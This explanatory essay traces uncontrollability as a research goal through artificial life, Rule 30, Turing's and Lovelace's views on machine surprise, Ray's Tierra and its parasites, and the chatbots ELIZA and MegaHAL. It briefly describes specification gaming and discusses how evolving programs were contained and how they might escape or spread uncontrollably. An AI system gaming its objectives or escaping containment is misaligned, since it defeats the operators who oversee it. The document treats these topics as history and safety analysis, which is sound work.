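# Uncontrollability as a research goal in artificial life and open-ended AI

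## What it means to want a system that cannot be fully controlled

Uncontrollability as a research goal means trying to build a computer system that does things its maker neither planned nor foresaw. Researchers have pursued versions of this goal in artificial life, evolutionary computation, the study of open-endedness and some early chatbots (programs that converse in text). They often hoped for unplanned results, but people concerned with AI safety later read some of those results as warnings. Part of the disagreement arises because the word "uncontrollable" covers several different conditions.

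### The four fields

Artificial life is the study of life through building lifelike systems in software, machines or chemistry. The computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the name and organised the field's first conference, at Los Alamos in 1987. In *Artificial Life*, he argued that nobody can derive general principles of life from a single example, and life on Earth is the only one biology has. Since extraterrestrial life is unlikely to become available for study, researchers would have to make more examples themselves. Bedau explains in *Artificial life* that a traditional AI program had a central controller with access to the whole state of the system and the power to change any part of it. An artificial-life model has no such controller. The programmer writes rules for many small parts, each of which responds only to its own surroundings, then runs them and watches what the whole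 does. Researchers call it emergence when the whole behaves in ways that nobody wrote into the rules of the parts.

Evolutionary computation is problem solving by repeated variation and selection. John Holland pioneered its best-known form, the genetic algorithm, which Bedau illustrates with the search for the shortest route between two cities. The program begins with a population of random itineraries, each coded as a string that serves as its chromosome. A fitness function scores each itinerary by the reciprocal of its total length, so shorter routes score higher. The program then replaces low scorers with altered copies of high scorers. Mutation changes elements of a string at random, and crossover joins pieces of two strings. Over many generations, the routes improve. The programmer specifies what counts as a better route without specifying the route itself.

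A search for the shortest route ends when the program finds it. Life on Earth has shown no sign of reaching such an end. Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new artefacts, such as organisms, programs, designs or tasks, without settling into repetition. Open-endedness researchers try to build systems with this capacity. The subject developed partly within artificial life, and Bedau includes determining what is inevitable in life's open-ended evolution among that field's grand challenges. He lists it next to a problem about control, which is how far people can predict the consequences of interfering with the evolution of organisms and ecosystems.

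AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, even when they run exactly as coded. One concern is specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal score or instruction but doesn't do what the designer wanted. For example, if the route-finder's programmer forgets to require that an itinerary reach the second city, the best score goes to one that barely leaves the first. Another concern is containment, which means keeping a system's effects inside a boundary such as a simulated computer.

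### Unpredictable, undirected, uncontained

"Out of control" can describe a system that is unpredictable, undirected or uncontained. The designer of an unpredictable system cannot foresee its behaviour in detail, even with full knowledge of the rules. In an undirected search, the designer sets the conditions for variation and selection but specifies no goal. An uncontained system can act outside the boundary its operators set, or they cannot stop it. In everyday speech, "out of control" usually means uncontained.

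A system can be uncontrollable in one sense but not in others. A genetic algorithm that searches for routes is directed, because its fitness function defines the goal, but its programmer cannot predict which route will win. A lorry with failed brakes on a long straight hill is uncontained, but its path is easy to predict.

The cleanest case of unpredictability with no loss of containment is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together under one fixed rule, where each cell's next state depends only on the present states of the cells around it. In the early 1980s Stephen Wolfram surveyed the simplest kind, a single row of black and white cells from which the computer works out the next row, and then the next. Three cells determine the colour of each new one: the cell directly above and that cell's left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings,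 so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 256 possible rules. Rule 30 goes like this. If the cell above or the cell above-right is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the cell above-left. If both are white, it takes the same colour as the cell above-left. From a single black cell, the first five rows come out as follows, with # for black:

```
....#....
...###...
..##..#..
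.##.####.
##..#...#
```

Rule 30 produces a far more complex pattern than Wolfram first expected from so simple a rule, as he recalled in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). The pattern has some regularity on the left, but its centre column looks random. In the first billion rows, the column never becomes periodic and contains 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answering three questions: whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether the two colours balance exactly in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least on the order of n steps of computation. Running the rule directly takes on the order of n² cell updates. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, on the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

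The claim that one has to run Rule 30 to see what it does reflects the present state of knowledge. Nobody has found a real shortcut to the middle column or proved that none exists. But a series of white triangles runs along the right-hand edge of the pattern, and Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler explains why their sizes follow an exact law that depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number. A designer can therefore know a great deal about one part of a system and almost nothing about another. Watching a system for a while does not always reveal how it will behave later. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose middle column looks quite random for 200 steps and then, after step 251, stays at a single value for more than a million steps.

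Rule 30 stays contained even if its operator cannot predict a single cell. Its pattern is a set of marks in a computer's memory or on squared paper, the rule never changes, the same starting row always gives the same pattern, and the operator can stop at any row. To conclude that an unpredictable system is uncontained, one must also show that this particular system has some channel through which it can affect things outside, and that some of what it might do through that channel would defeat the people trying to stop it. Where both are true, unpredictability matters a good deal, because the operators cannot check in advance everything the system will do.

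### How surprise became a mark of success

Langton gave a theoretical reason to expect surprises. Alan Turing had proved that no machine can tell, for every other machine, whether it will ever halt just by inspecting its description. Rice and others extended the result to every non-trivial property of an arbitrary machine's future behaviour. For some machines, Langton concluded, "there is no recourse but to run them and see how they behave". The theorems rule out only a method that works for all machines, and many particular machines are still easy to predict. Langton saw the same problem in reverse. Someone who wants a certain behaviour often has no procedure for deriving the rules that would produce it and must search for them by trial and error, and evolution is one way to do this.

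Researchers with this outlook came to prize surprise because they wanted to know whether lifelike behaviour can arise from simple parts without a controller. A programmer who writes the behaviour in learns nothing about that question, but behaviour that appears unexpectedly gives at least some reason to think that it came from the parts. Surprise therefore worked as a rough check that nobody had put the result in by hand. The check is rough because programmers who think things through less carefully beforehand will be surprised more often.

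The argument over what surprise proves is older than the field. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She saw its role as helping people make available what they already knew.

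Turing (1950) took this as an objection to the idea that machines might think. He first considered a variant, that a machine can never do anything really new, and answered by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He thought a better variant was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because one can answer that claim directly. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he replied. He put this down to his own hasty or incomplete calculations, in which he might assume that the voltages at two points were equal. By the time he had done the experiment he had forgotten the assumption, so the result surprised him.

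Turing expected his critic to answer that such surprises come from a creative act by the person surprised and reflect no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Rule 30 is a good counterexample, since Wolfram knew the whole rule and still guessed wrong about what it would do.

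Turing's paper also includes a case in which the observer does not know the rule. He had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Turing, who knew the program, could in principle have worked out any reply by hand. Unpredictability therefore depends on the observer, meaning the person or model to whom something is new or foreseeable.

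Near the end of the paper, Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection. He wrote that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this contrast, he found it strange to say, as Lovelace had, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

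Turing was offering to give up less control than his remark suggests when quoted alone. He thought intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the complete discipline of computation, because a larger departure gives random behaviour or pointless loops. He recommended a random element in the learning process but left the experimenter in charge of selection, so he accepted some unpredictability and kept the search directed. He hardly addressed containment, except in an analogy with an atomic pile. Most minds, he suggested, resemble a pile below critical size, in which a disturbance from outside dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance would very likely grow until it destroyed the whole pile. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in a corresponding sense, so that one idea fed into it would lead to a whole train of others. He wanted a machine that could multiply ideas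 in this way, and he did not comment on the destruction of the pile.

### Did Turing change Lovelace's claim?

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix thinks Turing conflated originality with surprise. Her paper *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021) points out that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and that originating something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising someone. A rainbow may surprise a person without having originated anything. A friend's original theorem may surprise nobody if the friend produces such things regularly. A mother who cannot anticipate what her toddler will do next does not call the child original for that reason. Turing relied on anticipation again in a 1951 BBC broadcast, where he said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program led it to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated".

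Delacroix suggests why Turing might have done so. Anyone who wants to show that machines can be autonomous must not assume it at the outset, and observers' failure to predict a machine looks like neutral evidence. She objects that this methodological convenience then narrows what is being studied. She separates trivial surprises, which only expose a gap in someone's calculation, from surprises that lead people to revise their understanding of something. She counts Turing's voltages as trivial, but not Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which led experts to reconsider widely shared strategic assumptions. Even so, she denies that the program originated anything, because it made a legal move within known rules and the experts worked out what the move meant. On her account, originating something requires interpreting shared expectations and challenging them while remaining intelligible to the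 people who hold them.

She is surely right about how to read Lovelace, and could have cited more of Lovelace's own text in support. In the note just before the famous one, Lovelace imagines people inventing laws for series "in an arbitrary manner", setting the engine to work on them, and reaching numerical results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". That is close to what Wolfram did with his 256 rules, though Lovelace expected little from it beyond "a kind of philosophical amusement". Still, Lovelace granted that the engine would produce unexpected results and, two paragraphs later, denied that it originates anything, so it is hard to believe that the denial was about surprise.

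Delacroix's verdict on machines is more open to dispute than the distinction between kinds of surprise, because it depends on a demanding definition of originality and a judgement about what the systems of 2021 lacked. The distinction depends on neither, and it matters to anyone who counts surprises as successes. A programmer's surprise is evidence of a gap in the programmer's expectations, but showing that the system did something interesting requires separate evidence.

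### What would count as evidence of wanting to lose control

The historical question is which kinds of uncontrollability these researchers wanted, and whether any of them wanted loss of control for its own sake, as the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has suggested, or accepted it in pursuit of something else. Their writings are the obvious evidence, but also the easiest to misread. Langton cites a 1989 robotics paper by Brooks and Flynn, *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, whose title could describe robots that are unpredictable, undirected or impossible to stop. The systems people built narrow the possibilities, because one can check whether a program had a fitness function and whether it could affect anything outside the computer it ran on.

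The controls that researchers kept may be the most telling evidence of what they wanted, because people seldom draw attention to such controls. Readers of Turing remember the teacher who doesn't know what is happening inside the learning machine more readily than the experimenter whose judgment takes the place of natural selection. Someone who wanted to lose control for its own sake should have been willing to give up the means of keeping it, such as the choice of what survives, the boundary around the system and the power to switch it off. Surprise doesn't require giving up the boundary or the switch, since a program running Rule 30 can produce unexpected patterns and still be closed at any time.

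## Tierra and artificial life: evolution with no goal set by the programmer

About 160 people attended the first artificial-life workshop at Los Alamos in September 1987. Many had been working in isolation, but Langton wrote in the preface to the 1989 proceedings that a good number left with much the same vision. *An Artificial Life Anthology* (2026), compiled by jsr, reprints the passage, in which he prefers bottom-up to top-down modelling, "local rather than global control" and "emergent rather than prespecified behavior".

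A flock of simulated birds at the workshop illustrated his idea. Craig Reynolds, of the computer company Symbolics, had instructed each bird to avoid obstacles, avoid hitting its neighbours and stay close to them. He gave no instructions for how the flock as a whole should move, but the birds flew together. In one of his films, the flock divides to pass a pillar. Without being scripted to, one bird hits the pillar, flutters for a moment and then struggles along behind the rest.

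To produce the same film from the top down, a programmer would have to work out in advance everything that happens when the birds interact, which Langton thought was probably impossible in general. His case for doing without a central controller was therefore partly practical, because a designer who cannot calculate the behaviour of the whole can still write rules for the parts and run them. He also applied the argument to evolution. A rigid environment specified by hand makes evolution rigid and predictable, and the participants concluded that the fitness criteria should emerge from the system too.

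Not every program at the workshop met that standard. The zoologist Richard Dawkins showed one that bred "biomorphs", branching line drawings that often look like insects or sea creatures. The program displays a set of variants, a person picks one, and the program breeds the next set from it. The results were unpredictable, and Dawkins found shapes he had never imagined, but his taste decided which ones survived.

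Langton also wrote about what researchers would owe to anything they brought to life. Humanity already had the power to extinguish life and would soon be able to create it, he wrote, and he found it "hard to say which places the larger burden of responsibility on our shoulders". He argued that people who alter living things are responsible for the consequences, even though nobody can foresee them all. He also asked what could justify creating life in a computer and then ending it by "pulling the plug". His question was whether researchers would be entitled to stop their creations, and he did not raise the possibility that they might be unable to.

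### A computer built for mutation

Thomas Ray was an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had worked for years in the rain forests of Costa Rica. He built Tierra to study evolution itself, and not only its products, such as ants and vines. Tierra is a program in which much smaller programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. He added that synthetic life should evolve structures or processes "not designed-in or preconceived by the creator".

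Ray insisted on self-replication because it allows selection without a goal set by the programmer. In a genetic algorithm, the surrounding program chooses which candidates to copy, so someone has to define success. When organisms copy themselves, those that get copied more often become more common without any such definition. Ray thought artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection.

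Tierra's organisms are programs in machine code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out directly. They occupy a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which held 60,000 instructions in most of his runs. Each organism has its own simulated processor, with a few registers that store numbers such as the organism's location and length. The system gives each organism a short period of computing time in turn. Ray treated computing time as equivalent to energy and memory as equivalent to space. An organism can write only to memory that the system has allotted to it, but it can read and execute its neighbours' instructions.

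Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change produces a program that does nothing useful. Ray called it brittle and designed a more forgiving language. It has only 32 instructions, which is the same order of magnitude as the number of amino acids or DNA codons. Ordinary programs also jump to exact numerical addresses, so a small change breaks the jump. Tierra's organisms jump by matching patterns instead. Two of the 32 instructions serve only as markers, written 0 and 1. To reach the pattern 1100, a program issues a jump followed by the complement, 0011, and the system searches outwards for the nearest match. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to one another by complementary shape and need no coordinates.

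Ray wrote a single organism by hand, 80 instructions long, and called it the ancestor. All it can do is copy itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of memory of that length. Then it calls a routine that copies it into the new block one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the copy its own processor, and the parent starts on another copy.

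Variation comes from errors that Ray introduced on purpose. The system flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or about one error in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor. It also flips bits at random anywhere in the soup, much as cosmic rays damage DNA. Occasionally it executes an instruction slightly wrongly, so that an operation that should add one adds two or nothing.

When organisms have filled a set share of the soup, typically 80 per cent, a routine called the Reaper starts to kill whichever one is at the head of a queue. Newborn organisms join at the back. An organism that makes an error moves towards the head, and one that succeeds at certain difficult operations can move back a place. Faulty programs therefore tend to die young, and the risk of death generally rises with age. The Reaper frees a dead organism's memory without erasing its code.

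Tierra does not score its organisms. Ray told the university's magazine that he "gave up control of the system to evolving entities" (Messenger, *Digital Darwinism*, 1992), and the journalist Kevin Kelly later used Tierra to argue more generally for giving up control. In the same interview, though, Ray made an exception for the physics and chemistry of the organisms' world. This included how much computing time an organism received for its size. Giving every organism equal time favoured short programs, giving time in proportion to length favoured neither short nor long ones, and Ray could also set the rule to favour long ones. In one run that favoured long programs, the organisms grew beyond 23,000 instructions. Ray therefore had considerable influence over where evolution went, although he set no goal for it.

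### Parasites, and what came after them

Ray first ran the finished system on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom. Steven Levy (1992), in *Artificial Life*, describes how Ray watched a chart of the number of organisms of each length. Copies of the ancestor filled the soup at first. A strain of 79 instructions then appeared and overtook them, followed by some slightly shorter ones. Then the bar for organisms of only 45 instructions began to grow, which puzzled Ray because he thought a program needed at least 60 or so to copy itself.

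The change that produces such an organism can be as small as one bit. The ancestor's copying routine begins at the marker 1100, and the ancestor's end carries the marker 1110. If a mutation changes the third symbol of the copying marker, the two become identical:

```
ancestor   1111 ........ 1100 ........ 1110
           start         copier        end

mutant     1111 ........ 1110 ........ 1110
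           start         false end     true end
```

When the mutant measures itself, it stops at the false end instead of the real one and calculates its length as 45 instructions. It then requests memory for 45 instructions and copies only the first 45 into its offspring. The copying routine comes after those, so the offspring doesn't have one.

The short organism can reproduce in the soup only when a complete organism is nearby. It measures itself, obtains a block of memory and calls for a copying routine by issuing the pattern 0011. Nothing in its own code matches, so the search continues into the surrounding memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions in each direction, and stops at a neighbour's copier. The short organism's processor then executes the neighbour's code. Its registers still hold its own location and length, so the routine copies the short organism. The host loses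 nothing directly, but it gains a competitor with barely half as much code to copy.

That advantage lasts only while hosts are plentiful. As parasites displace hosts in the soup, more of them are out of range of any copying routine. Each failed call counts as an error, which moves the parasite towards the head of the Reaper's queue. When enough parasites have died, the hosts recover and the cycle begins again. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell as ecologists' standard predator-prey equations describe.

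Some organisms of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. Ray tested this by placing one parasite between two of them. The parasite reproduced for a while and then disappeared, whereas it could coexist indefinitely with the ancestor. In Levy's account, the resistant hosts had stopped leaving their size and location in the registers, so a parasite that borrowed their code lost the record of its own size and location. Resistant strains dominated some runs for long periods, until a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the defence. It descended in one step from the 45-instruction kind, when seven instructions of unknown origin replaced a single one. Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant hosts, and none could invade.

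Organisms then evolved that exploited the parasites. One that Ray labelled 80gai was as long as the ancestor but differed from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite borrows 80gai's copying routine, the routine ends by jumping into 80gai's own reproductive cycle instead of returning control to the parasite. That cycle measures 80gai again and loads its location and length into the parasite's registers. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of 80gai. Ray called organisms like this hyperparasites. They drove the parasites to extinction, in one run at around 550 million executed instructions, and Ray thought he would never see parasites again.

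Without parasites, the soup filled with close relatives, and some of these became shorter by relying on one another. One type, 61 instructions long, jumped to a marker at the tail of the organism next to it in memory. If that neighbour was of the same type, execution ran off the neighbour's end and back into the beginning of the organism that had jumped, which could then continue. Otherwise, reproduction failed. This type was nearly a quarter shorter than the ancestor, but control regularly passed through the gap between two organisms. A program of 27 instructions, which Ray called a cheater, came to occupy such gaps. It captured the processor as control passed, loaded its own location and size, and used the others' processor time to copy itself.

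He also ran experiments on organisms he had not designed. In one, he switched off mutation and put 20 kinds of self-sufficient organism of different lengths into one soup. After 30 million instructions, eight kinds were left. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 kinds survived, counting the parasite. Field ecologists had seen a similar effect, in which a predator holds down the strongest competitor and leaves space for weaker ones.

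### How surprised was Ray?

Researchers at Los Alamos had told Ray that the project would take years and that mutations would bring his programs to a halt, and he believed them. Ray told Levy that he first ran Tierra just to get it working, with a more or less complete instruction set and an ancestor written to test the simulator. He planned to write better organisms later but never had to. According to Levy, the first arms race happened within ten minutes, or about two million instructions at the laptop's speed.

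"Innovation was the surprising thing," Ray told Messenger. Its speed contradicted what experienced people believed about machine code, so this was more than the trivial kind of surprise that Delacroix sets aside, where somebody has merely miscalculated. Ray had hoped for something like it, and told Levy, "In my wildest dreams that was what I wanted." But he was surprised to get it so soon, and he had not foreseen the particular tricks.

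Ray's design made those tricks possible. Parasites can arise in Tierra because organisms can execute one another's code and because a search for a marker continues past an organism's own boundary. Ray chose both rules, and he explained in his 1991 paper that the operating system and instruction set determine which relationships can arise, including that of parasite and host. Someone who studied the rules closely enough might have predicted parasites. After the first run Ray could predict them, since they usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Hardly anyone would have predicted the details. After one very long run he found an organism that used "unrolling the loop", a technique in which a program copies several items on each pass through a loop so that the loop repeats fewer times. Human programmers had invented the technique long before, but Ray said that the organism's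 version, though it worked, was so jumbled that nobody would have written it sober.

Ray's background as an ecologist also affected what he recognised in the soup. He saw parasites, immunity and social behaviour, and admitted that it would probably take longer to appreciate anything peculiar to digital organisms. As a result, his most celebrated surprises are ones that biologists already had names for.

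Eventually Tierra stopped producing new kinds of organism that were interesting in this way, though mutation kept producing new sequences. The long runs in the 1991 paper already showed some sign of this. When Ray favoured neither short nor long programs, organisms around 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another million or two, organisms of 400 to 800 instructions took over. The mixture within that range kept changing, sometimes chaotically, but Ray had not seen a community settle into a substantially different range. Two communities died out when their organisms had grown so long that almost every copy probably contained an error.

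Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, explained why complexity had not kept growing. He had left the organisms free to evolve into anything, but in a small, uniform world, a program of 20 to 60 instructions that copies itself quickly will usually beat a sophisticated one that takes longer to copy. "There is just no need to do anything more complicated," he wrote. Ray saw this problem before researchers had worked out statistics for judging whether evolution is open-ended.

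### Keeping the organisms inside

Ray originally planned to release his programs into the memory of a real computer. According to Levy, he intended to use an isolated machine labeled "containment facility," with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. When he visited Los Alamos in late 1989, he described the idea to Langton and the physicist Doyne Farmer. They suggested that, since any computer can imitate any other, he could invent a computer that nobody had built, simulate it, and let the organisms evolve in its language. An organism carried out on a disk would then not run on other computers without the simulation.

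Ray took the advice and used a simulated computer, giving the danger as his most urgent reason. Evolution in real machine code might lead to viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. Inside a simulated machine, the organisms were "nothing more than data", about as threatening as a text file. A further reason, which he thought might make the safety question moot, was that real machine languages are so brittle that evolution might not get far in them. The simulated computer both contained the organisms and let them survive mutation. Because containment required him to give up very little, his choice of it in 1989 is only modest evidence of how much he valued it.

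In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, Farmer and Belin (1990) expected that within 50 to 100 years people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve beyond their original form. They thought such organisms could be "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity". Alletta Belin worked at a law firm, and the paper moves quickly from science to policy.

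Farmer and Belin used computer viruses as an example of something already halfway to life. They listed properties associated with life, such as self-reproduction, a stored description of oneself and the ability to evolve, and found that viruses had most of them. Viruses fell short most clearly on evolution, since they changed mainly because people rewrote them, and a random change almost always broke the program. Farmer and Belin thought it likely that someone would eventually create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve, and that it would then progress far beyond its first form. Ray was trying to give his organisms this capacity. Farmer and Belin also describe an earlier system called VENUS, in which mutating programs compete in a specialised environment and cannot get into the computer's operating system. They add that all responsible researchers in artificial life follow such a protocol.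 Ray's bars and label suggest that newcomers had to learn this protocol from people like Farmer.

The paper's gravest warning is about people who would have reasons not to contain what they built. It expects armies to find self-reproducing machines extremely useful. Once such machines were in place, even a general agreement to dismantle them might come too late, and they could be "literally out of our control". They would be uncontained in the full sense, because nobody could stop them, even if they behaved predictably and reproduced exactly as their designers intended.

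But Farmer and Belin did not want the research to stop, because they thought economic incentives would produce artificial life anyway and that studying it would help people guide it. They were also fairly relaxed about humanity's eventual replacement. No species lasts for ever, they wrote, and if people did the job well, their successors might be wiser and more intelligent than humans. They based their forecast on extrapolated computer power, which they expected to match the human brain's by about 2025, and on software breakthroughs that they admitted they could not date.

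The computer-security researcher Eugene Spafford came to the subject from dealing with viruses that were already loose. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), he compared viruses against Farmer and Belin's list and found that they came close to meeting it, though he did not think they were alive. He argued that releasing a virus as an experiment was unethical and also bad science, since such experiments had no controls and the owners of the affected machines had not consented. Some viruses had begun as supposedly harmless trials and were still damaging computers years later. Spafford concluded that experiments with nearly living systems can be hazardous, and that real life matters more than artificial life. He was objecting to careless release, which Ray had taken some trouble to avoid.

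### A nature reserve on the internet

By 1995 Ray had a reason to take more risk. He believed complex organisms evolve in large, varied and changing environments, and the internet was the largest and most varied environment a program could have. He proposed that thousands of people run Tierra in the background on their internet-connected computers. Organisms would move between these machines and use their spare processing power.

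Ray expected such a world to favor abilities other than fast copying alone. Spare computing time is most plentiful at night, so an organism might do well by migrating around the planet to stay on the dark side. It would need to sense conditions on distant machines and avoid arriving on the best one at the same time as all the others. Ray hoped that this would set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to about 600 million years ago.

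The proposal contains Ray's fullest argument for setting no goal. He wrote that people know how to breed poor wild corn into high-yielding corn, but not how to breed algae into corn. Someone who had seen only algae could not picture corn, and even a complete description of corn would not show them how to breed it from algae. Ray imagined biologists arriving on a planet at the start of its Cambrian explosion with a list of useful species. He argued that trying to hurry evolution towards those species would probably fail and would tend to inhibit the growth of diversity. It would be more productive to let evolution run and then look through the results for something useful, as people had done with silk moths and penicillin mould.

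In his 1991 paper, Ray had quoted the theorist Peter Cariani, who observed that devices which evolve their own criteria of success "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because their criteria might diverge from ours. In 1995 he proposed to solve this problem by letting programs evolve wild in the reserve and then domesticating the useful ones. Digital naturalists would explore the reserve, capture promising organisms and breed them to improve whatever was useful while "diminishing unruly wild behavior". Before delivery to customers, the programs would probably have to be neutered so that they could not multiply, and they would run where no mutations occurred.

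He was just as firm that the organisms would stay inside the reserve. They would still exist only in simulated computers and never touch the real network. When an organism executed an instruction to send a message or move, the Tierra software, which humans had written and which did not evolve, would interpret the instruction and pass the information to another copy of Tierra. Ray added in *Network Tierra FAQ* that if an organism asked to go to a network address, the system would convert the request into the nearest address of a machine running Tierra. Organisms could not reach the disk or any memory outside the block that Tierra had set aside. Tierra did not copy itself or move, so it would be present only where somebody had chosen to install it, and that person could shut it down at any time.

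To make this easier to accept, Ray compared Tierra with e-mail. Mail programs pass along messages from "processes that are completely out of control: humans". People are sometimes malicious, but their messages cross the network as data and do no harm there. Ray argued that messages from wild digital organisms would be just as harmless, and that the program carrying them would be "as well behaved as the mail program".

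The comparison was unlucky, because in November 1988 a worm written by a Cornell student had disrupted thousands of computers on the internet, spreading partly through sendmail, a widely used mail program. A debugging feature in sendmail let a message include commands that the receiving computer would run. Data is harmless only if the program receiving it treats it as data. Ray's argument therefore depends on Tierra having no comparable mistake, and a huge mutating population would give Tierra many strange inputs that no programmer had thought to test.

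A mutant could plausibly crash someone's copy of Tierra, but an escape is much less plausible. The mutant would also have to contain, by accident, working code for a real processor, which is very unlikely because real machine code is so brittle. Ray did not rely on this argument alone. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura, known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

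The organisms could also cause trouble without leaving Tierra, by generating too much network traffic. Ray did not know how much they would generate, so he planned hard limits on how much each could send, "to prevent mutants from spewing to the net". If that was not enough, he would charge them for using the network, so that natural selection would favor organisms that used it sparingly. His plans for domestication also deliberately allowed programs to run outside Tierra. The new owners of captured programs might translate them into code for real computers to make them run faster. The programs would then no longer be confined by a language that works only in Tierra, and safety would depend on the neutering and the absence of mutation.

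The reserve is a better test of Ray's priorities than the original Tierra. At first, a closed world suited both his research and his neighbours. By 1995 he thought that world's small size and uniformity were holding evolution back, which gave him a motive to open it. He enlarged it to the scale of the internet but kept it closed. He worried that volunteers would use the off switch too readily, because they might get bored and quit within weeks when evolution could need years. He asked them for a long commitment but left the decision to them.

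The project moved slowly. Ray was still preparing the reserve in July 1996, according to *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* (Ray 1996). The network experiments that Ray and Joseph Hart reported in 1998 started with organisms that already had two types of cell, one to gather information about other machines and one to reproduce, so evolution did not have to invent the division of labour between cells from nothing. Natural selection could preserve both types over long periods of evolution, but it did not add a third.

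## Chatbots that learned from strangers and chose surprising replies

Ray's organisms interacted only with one another and with the software that ran them, but a chatbot takes its input from people, and its designer cannot know what they will type. Some early designers still controlled the replies by writing every line by hand, while others let the program learn sentences from its users. Jason Hutchens, an engineer at the University of Western Australia, built one of these learning programs to choose replies it calculated to be surprising.

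### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. Keywords in the user's sentence triggered rules for taking the sentence apart, and the program then built a reply from a script (Weizenbaum, 1966). When a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA swapped the pronouns and returned "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she mentioned her mother, it asked her to say more about her family. The script didn't change as people used it, so someone with a copy could work out what the program would do.

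ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's statements back. Weizenbaum later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that this was convenient because a psychiatrist can ask to hear about the San Francisco fishing fleet without seeming ignorant.

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for research into how people and machines converse, including how they misinterpret each other, rather than a chatbot. Shrager also discusses a short 1962 article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent". It describes a simple strategy for the board game gomoku, and Weizenbaum was interested in how a program using it could "create and maintain a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He was interested in whether a program seemed spontaneous to an onlooker, whereas Ray hoped his programs would actually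 do something new.

The surprise in ELIZA's case came from its users. *How MegaHAL Works*, Hutchens's description of his own chatbot, lists three reactions to ELIZA that disturbed Weizenbaum. Some practising psychiatrists believed the program could grow into an almost fully automatic form of psychotherapy. Users quickly became emotionally involved, and Weizenbaum's secretary demanded to be left alone with it. Some people thought it was a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand language.

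Weil (2015), in *Seriously Writing SIRI*, points out that the secretary certainly knew ELIZA was code. Knowing this did not protect her from the illusion. Weizenbaum's surprise was not trivial in Delacroix's sense, because it changed his view of people. Nothing in their reactions suggested that ELIZA had abilities he had overlooked.

Shrager writes that ELIZA "escaped" into the world, meaning it spread without any action or intention on Weizenbaum's part. The original was lost for over 50 years. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes a working restoration in which 96 per cent of the code is exactly as it was found. The restorers left in a bug that affects users who type numbers, because they thought finding bugs added to the authenticity.

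### How MegaHAL picked its replies

In April 1995 Hutchens invited Usenet readers to "Have a weird conversation with a computer". His program, MegaHAL, learned from what visitors typed. He reproduces the announcement in the code repository *MegaHAL*. He entered a later version of the program in the 1998 Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges converse by keyboard with programs and people and rank them by how human they seem. *Introducing MegaHAL*, by Hutchens and Alder, describes how that version worked.

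It used Markov models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the few items before it. The mathematician Claude Shannon had produced text this way in 1949 using a novel. He picked a word at random, opened the book somewhere else, read until he met that word again and wrote down the word that followed it. He then repeated this with the new word. Short stretches of the result resemble English, but the text as a whole doesn't mean anything.

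MegaHAL first divides a sentence into words and the spaces or punctuation between them. It treats both as symbols, so a user who habitually types two spaces after a full stop will teach it to do the same. One of its two models predicts the symbol that follows any four symbols, and the other predicts the symbol that comes before them. Four symbols are two words and two separators, and Hutchens had found that a prediction needs two words of context for the output to look like natural language.

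MegaHAL uses the second model to help make its replies relevant. It picks out keywords from the user's sentence, discarding common words such as "the" and changing others, so that "my" becomes "your". It then builds each candidate reply around a keyword. The forward model continues from the keyword to the end of the sentence, and the backward model adds the words that come before the keyword.

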